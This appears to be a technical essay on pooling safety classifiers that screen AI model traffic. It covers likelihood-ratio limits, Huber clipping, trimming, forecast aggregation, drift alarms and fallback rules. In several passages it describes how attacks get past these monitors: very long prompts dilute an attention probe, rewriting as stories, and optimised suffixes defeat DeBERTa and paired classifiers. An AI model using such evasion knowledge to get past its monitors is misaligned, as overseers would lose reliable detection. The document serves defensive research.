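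The averaging probably explains the failure. As an invented example, suppose a harmful request is 100 tokens long and each of its tokens gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary one. The request then has 94% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only 1.6% in a 900,000-token prompt.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
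| Attention probe, short training prompts | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, long prompts added to training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Probe that averages within short windows and takes the highest | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe, highest token scores instead of an average | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |

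The attention probe's flags remained strong evidence on long prompts, but its passes became almost uninformative, with the likelihood ratio of a pass rising from 0.10 on short prompts to 0.88 on long ones. An operator who monitored only the false alarm rate would have missed this failure, because that rate fell from 0.3% to 0.0%. A cascade escalates only the prompts on which the probe is uncertain, so it wouldn't have helped with the attacks the probe missed if the probe had given them very low scores.

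Adding long prompts to the training data fixed the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. The window-based probe did nearly as well without training on long prompts. Neither fix carries over to other shifts. The probe trained on long prompts, for example, still missed 35.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Flash Lite's result also shows that a language model isn't automatically a safe backup for a probe, because long prompts can defeat both.

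Miscalibrated extreme scores are harder to notice. Suppose that A returns 0.9999 on 1% of inputs and that one in 50 of those is benign. The right score is 0.98, so A's log-odds should be 3.9 instead of 9.2. This error adds only 0.02 percentage points to A's expected calibration error, so a low average error is little evidence that the scores that matter most to the pool are well calibrated.

An extreme or misleading score can also come from a software fault. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested reasoning models, which write hidden reasoning before they answer. If the limit on output length is too low, the reasoning uses it up, the reply is empty, and the software records a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens, three such models returned no valid scores on 100 inputs each. OpenAI's o3, one of the three, needed 46 tokens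 to score half of the benign inputs and 117 to score half of the attacks. With a limit between those figures, it would fail more often on attacks than on benign inputs. An operator should record an empty reply as a missing verdict, not as a pass.

### A limit on trust

A simple model shows how much the possibility of failure should reduce a classifier's influence. Let d be its detection rate and f its false-positive rate when it works. Suppose it is broken on a share ε of exchanges, and then flags a share g of inputs whatever they contain. The likelihood ratio of a flag is

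$$\mathrm{LR}_{\text{flag}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)d+\varepsilon g}{(1-\varepsilon)f+\varepsilon g}$$

Suppose a classifier flags 95% of harmful inputs and one in 100,000 benign ones. If it never breaks, its flag has a likelihood ratio of 95,000. If it is broken 1% of the time, and then flags 5% of inputs whether or not they are harmful, the overall probability of a flag is 0.941 for a harmful input and 0.00051 for a benign one, so the ratio falls to about 1,850. When one input in 1,000 is harmful, this lowers the probability that a flagged input is harmful from 99% to 65%.

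Nearly all the false alarms now come from the broken state. Even if the working classifier never made a false alarm, the ratio would rise only to about 1,880. Testing millions more benign inputs to certify a lower false-positive rate is therefore wasted effort unless the tests also cover the conditions under which the classifier breaks. Shortening the failures by noticing them sooner helps much more. If the classifier is broken only 0.1% of the time, the ratio is about 15,800.

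The evidence from a pass has a similar limit. If a share ε of attacks use a method that always gets past the classifier, the likelihood ratio of a pass can't be below ε. With ε at 1%, a pass can subtract at most 4.6 from the log-odds of an attack, however well the classifier detects everything else.

The two limits differ in who controls ε. Ordinary users have no reason to cause false alarms, but attackers look for inputs that the classifier passes, and they share what works. The guard model's failure rate rose from 0.03 to 0.19 when the attack on the layered safeguards changed. If we treat these as miss rates and false positives are rare, a pass subtracted 3.5 before the change and 1.7 after it, a loss of about half its weight. If only a quarter of attackers had switched, the miss rate would have been 0.07 and a pass would have lost about a quarter of its weight. A sensible operator will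 therefore trust a strong classifier's passes less than its flags, unless tests with several kinds of attack justify more trust.

### Huber's clipped test

The broken-classifier model assumes that the operator knows how the classifier behaves when it fails. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, solved the problem without that assumption. In one version of his model, each observation comes from the expected distribution with probability 1 − ε and from a completely unknown one with probability ε. The ordinary likelihood-ratio test is fragile under this model because a single ratio near zero or infinity can ruin the whole product, as *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) points out. The logarithmic pool's veto is the same weakness.

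Huber proved that the best test against the worst possible contamination clips every ratio before multiplying:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\min\{C,\ \max\{c,\ \mathrm{LR}_i\}\} > t$$

Ratios between c and C count in full. The clipped ratio is the ordinary likelihood ratio for the two hardest distributions to tell apart that the contamination allows. For a classifier that only flags or passes, these are easy to find. The worst that can happen is that the broken classifier flags every benign input and passes every harmful one, so

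$$C = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)d}{(1-\varepsilon)f+\varepsilon}, \qquad c = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-d)+\varepsilon}{(1-\varepsilon)(1-f)}$$

With the same classifier and ε at 1%, C is 94 and c is 0.06, so a strong flag is worth at most about 1/ε. This limit is much lower than 1,850 because the broken classifier here flags every benign input instead of 5% of them.

That difference determines whether A stays near-decisive, so how A fails matters as much as how often it fails. Suppose again that B and C never return less than 0.05, so together they can subtract at most 5.9 from the log-odds. If both return 0.05 and the base rate is 50%, a flag from A with a likelihood ratio of 1,850 still leaves a probability of 0.84, while a flag with a ratio of 94 leaves 0.21.

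Choosing ε is the main practical difficulty. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) note in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* that no amount of data can reveal ε if the contaminating distribution is unspecified. Their alternative test, which doesn't need ε, finds the share of observations that are more probable under one hypothesis than the other and compares it with the share expected under each hypothesis. In an ensemble, this would amount to a vote that ignores how confident A is.

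Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, construct distributions for which a test that assumes slightly too little contamination (ε too low) does no better than chance, even with unlimited data. Setting ε slightly too high can greatly increase the amount of data needed, but the test still works. These examples are designed to be difficult and involve many observations, so they don't predict what happens with three classifiers, but they are a reason to choose ε on the high side.

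Huber also assumed that the uncontaminated distributions are known exactly. According to *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2021), his construction fails on raw samples, because a value that appears in only one of the two samples has a likelihood ratio of zero or infinity. The operator should therefore calibrate each classifier before clipping it. Clipping each classifier separately assumes that they fail independently, which is false if one attack defeats several.

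### Clipping, tempering and trimming

Tempering is an alternative to clipping that multiplies a classifier's log-odds by a weight below 1, as temperature scaling does. The table compares both methods with the median and with a Bayes sum that uses neither clipping nor tempering, at a base rate of 50%. In this comparison, clipping limits every score to between 0.01 and 0.99, and tempering halves A's log-odds.

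| Scores of A, B and C | State of A | Bayes sum | Clipped | Tempered | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999, 0.30, 0.20 | Working | 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| 0.95, 0.30, 0.20 | Working | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0.0001, 0.95, 0.95 | Fooled by an attack | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 0.000001, 0.95, 0.95 | Fooled by an attack | 0.0004 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| 0.9999, 0.05, 0.05 | False alarm | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

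Clipping and tempering give the same result when A returns 0.9999 or 0.0001, because halving those log-odds brings them to the clipping limits, but they differ at other scores. Tempering weakens A's moderate scores, which may be reliable, and sets no limit on extreme ones, so a sufficiently confident error still overrides the other classifiers. Tempering therefore suits a classifier that is overconfident at every score, while clipping suits one that is usually right but occasionally fails completely.

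The median handles every failure in the table well, but it is useless when A works. With B at 0.30 and C at 0.20, the median lies between 0.20 and 0.30 whatever A returns. In the running example it is 0.30, so it discards A's score, the only informative one. A trimmed mean has the same fault even in a larger ensemble, because it drops a strong flag raised by only one of ten classifiers.

Trimming has a theoretical justification. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, study a group in which up to k members are adversaries who can coordinate and who know both the right answer and the honest reports. Each member reports only "high" or "low". If the loss is absolute error and the share of adversaries is small enough, the best rule is to drop the k lowest and k highest reports and average the rest. For squared error, the best rule is also a simple function of the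 number of "high" reports. In a test on image classifiers, their rules beat majority voting and plain averaging, most clearly under squared error.

However, the proof assumes that all honest members are equally accurate. In that case, an unusual report is more likely to be an attack than a correct verdict the others missed, and dropping it does little harm. When one classifier is far more informative than the others, its correct verdicts will often be unusual. Weighting the median doesn't solve this, because a classifier with more than half the weight determines the median by itself.

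Trimming is safer within a group of similar classifiers, such as the language-model panel in Hasan's DNA-screening system. One faulty model can't move the panel's trimmed average far, and the system doesn't trim its other signals.

### When nobody knows which classifier is better

Research on robust forecast aggregation studies how to combine probabilities from sources of unknown quality. In *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017) consider two calibrated experts, one of whom knows everything the other knows and possibly more. The person combining their forecasts sees only the forecasts and doesn't know which expert is better informed. The aim is to minimise worst-case regret, which is the combined forecast's expected squared error minus that of a forecaster who has all the experts' evidence and knows how they obtained it.

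| Rule | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| Always return 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Follow the more extreme forecast | at least 0.0714 |
| Average the two forecasts | 0.0625 |
| Weight by precision | 0.0225 |

The average does worst when one expert knows nothing and returns 0.5 while the other knows the answer and returns 0 or 1. The average is then always 0.25 away from the truth. Following the more extreme forecast fails when the better expert has learned something that makes the case less clear. For example, if the weaker expert forecasts 0.2 and the better one forecasts 0.7, this rule picks 0.2.

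The best rule lies between the two. It weights each forecast x by its precision, 1/(x(1 − x)), or by the square root of the precision if the forecasts differ by more than 0.4. It combines forecasts of 0.99 and 0.30 into 0.87, and forecasts of 0.9999 and 0.30 into 0.985. No rule has a lower worst-case regret without knowing which forecaster is better informed.

An operator usually knows which classifier is strongest. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) points out that knowing the range of forecasts each expert gives is enough to tell which one is better informed, and that following that expert then has zero regret. This supports letting the strongest classifier decide alone, but only if the weaker ones have no evidence that it lacks.

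If the two experts have independent evidence instead, Arieli and colleagues' rule guesses the base rate from the average forecast and applies Bayes' rule, which gives a regret of 0.0260. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) lowered the regret to 0.0226 with a rule computed by algorithm. Chen, Peng and Tang get just below 0.0226 with a weighted sum of log-odds, though their figure relies on a numerical search for the worst case. No rule can get below 0.0225, so there is little left to gain for two experts.

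Arieli and colleagues prove that, with many independent experts, no rule can guarantee much better performance than always returning 0.5. The difficulty comes from not knowing the base rate, which an operator can estimate. The bound is also uninformative with fewer than about 1,000 experts.

A more serious limitation for safety classifiers is that these results assume calibrated experts. The worst case covers what information the experts might have, but not the possibility that an expert has stopped working. If a broken classifier output 0.9999, that score would almost completely determine the output of a precision-weighted pool.

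### Noticing the failure

Some failures can be detected from the classifier's scores. In the broken-classifier model, when one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, the working classifier flags about one exchange in 1,000, while the broken one flags 50 in 1,000. A few hundred exchanges are enough to notice the difference.

Leong tested a more general alarm on four safety classifiers. The alarm compares the distribution of the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample and goes off if the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is too big. Leong simulated 800 streams that changed from benign prompts to one of five kinds of shifted input. In 86.8% of them, the alarm went off after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream without a change. When it used the latest 100 scores, the delay averaged about 40 inputs.

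The change was easy to detect in these streams because nearly every input after it was harmful. In a simulation where a constant share of inputs was shifted, that share had to be about 20% for the alarm to detect the change 80% of the time. False alarms also rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the benign traffic came from a mixture of sources, and fell to 2.6% once Leong recalibrated the alarm on that mixture. The most important limitation is that the alarm detects changes in scores rather than accuracy. When attacks had pushed one classifier's scores down to a normal benign level, an alarm on that classifier missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs.

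A second classifier can reveal such attacks if the attacker hasn't targeted it. Leong added machine-optimised suffixes to 100 harmful prompts to get them past a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier, and 49 scored below its threshold. Leong then flagged any prompt for which the gap between DeBERTa's score and a companion classifier's was larger than on 95% of clean inputs.

| Companion classifiers | Attacks caught, of 49 | False alarms on clean inputs if independent |
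|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 37 | 5% |
| Text-Moderation | 46 | 5% |
| Text-Moderation and Llama Guard 3 | 48 | 9.8% |
| Those two and ShieldGemma | 48 | 14.3% |

The false-alarm rates are inferred from the thresholds; Leong didn't measure the ensemble's rate or hold it constant. Adding the second companion caught two more attacks but nearly doubled the expected false alarms. Adding the third caught no more attacks and increased the expected false alarms further. A looser threshold on Text-Moderation alone might have caught the same two attacks.

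The best companion for DeBERTa was also the classifier most similar to it, with the same architecture and fine-tuning data. Classifiers that share many ordinary errors can evidently still respond differently to a suffix optimised against one of them. The test included only four classifiers, so it can't show whether a different architecture generally helps.

The results are much worse when the attacker can optimise against both classifiers at once. In a small test with two versions of the same model, this attack defeated both on 6 of the 13 prompts that each had originally flagged. Leong's preprint lists nineteen corrections to an earlier version, and the later experiments are smaller than planned, so all these rates are rough.

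### What to do after an alarm

A fallback rule reduces or removes a classifier's influence when there is reason to think it has failed. The most dependable triggers are those the operator can check without using any classifier scores, such as a prompt longer than those in the tests, an unfamiliar language or an empty reply. The system then uses the classifier's likelihood ratio measured under those conditions, or a ratio of 1 if nobody has measured it. For the attention probe, this would mean running Gemini 2.5 Flash on every very long prompt, even those the probe passes. The drawback is the extra computation, since one prompt of 900,000 tokens takes at least as much as 90 prompts of 10,000.

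Disagreement between classifiers is a much more ambiguous trigger for dropping one of them. A's 0.9999 disagrees with B's 0.30 and C's 0.20 whether A is broken or is the only one that detected the harm. Dropping A would leave a combined probability of 0.10, so if A is right, the ensemble would miss the harm, just as it would by taking the median. When disagreement is the only sign of trouble, sending the exchange to a closer check is safer than ignoring A.

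If no closer check is available, blocking may still be the better choice. Suppose that the classifier in the broken-classifier model flags an exchange, two others pass it with a ratio of 0.1 each, and one exchange in 1,000 is harmful. The classifier then has a 96% chance of being broken, and the exchange has only a 1.8% chance of being harmful. But if a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, the system should block any exchange with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful, including this one.
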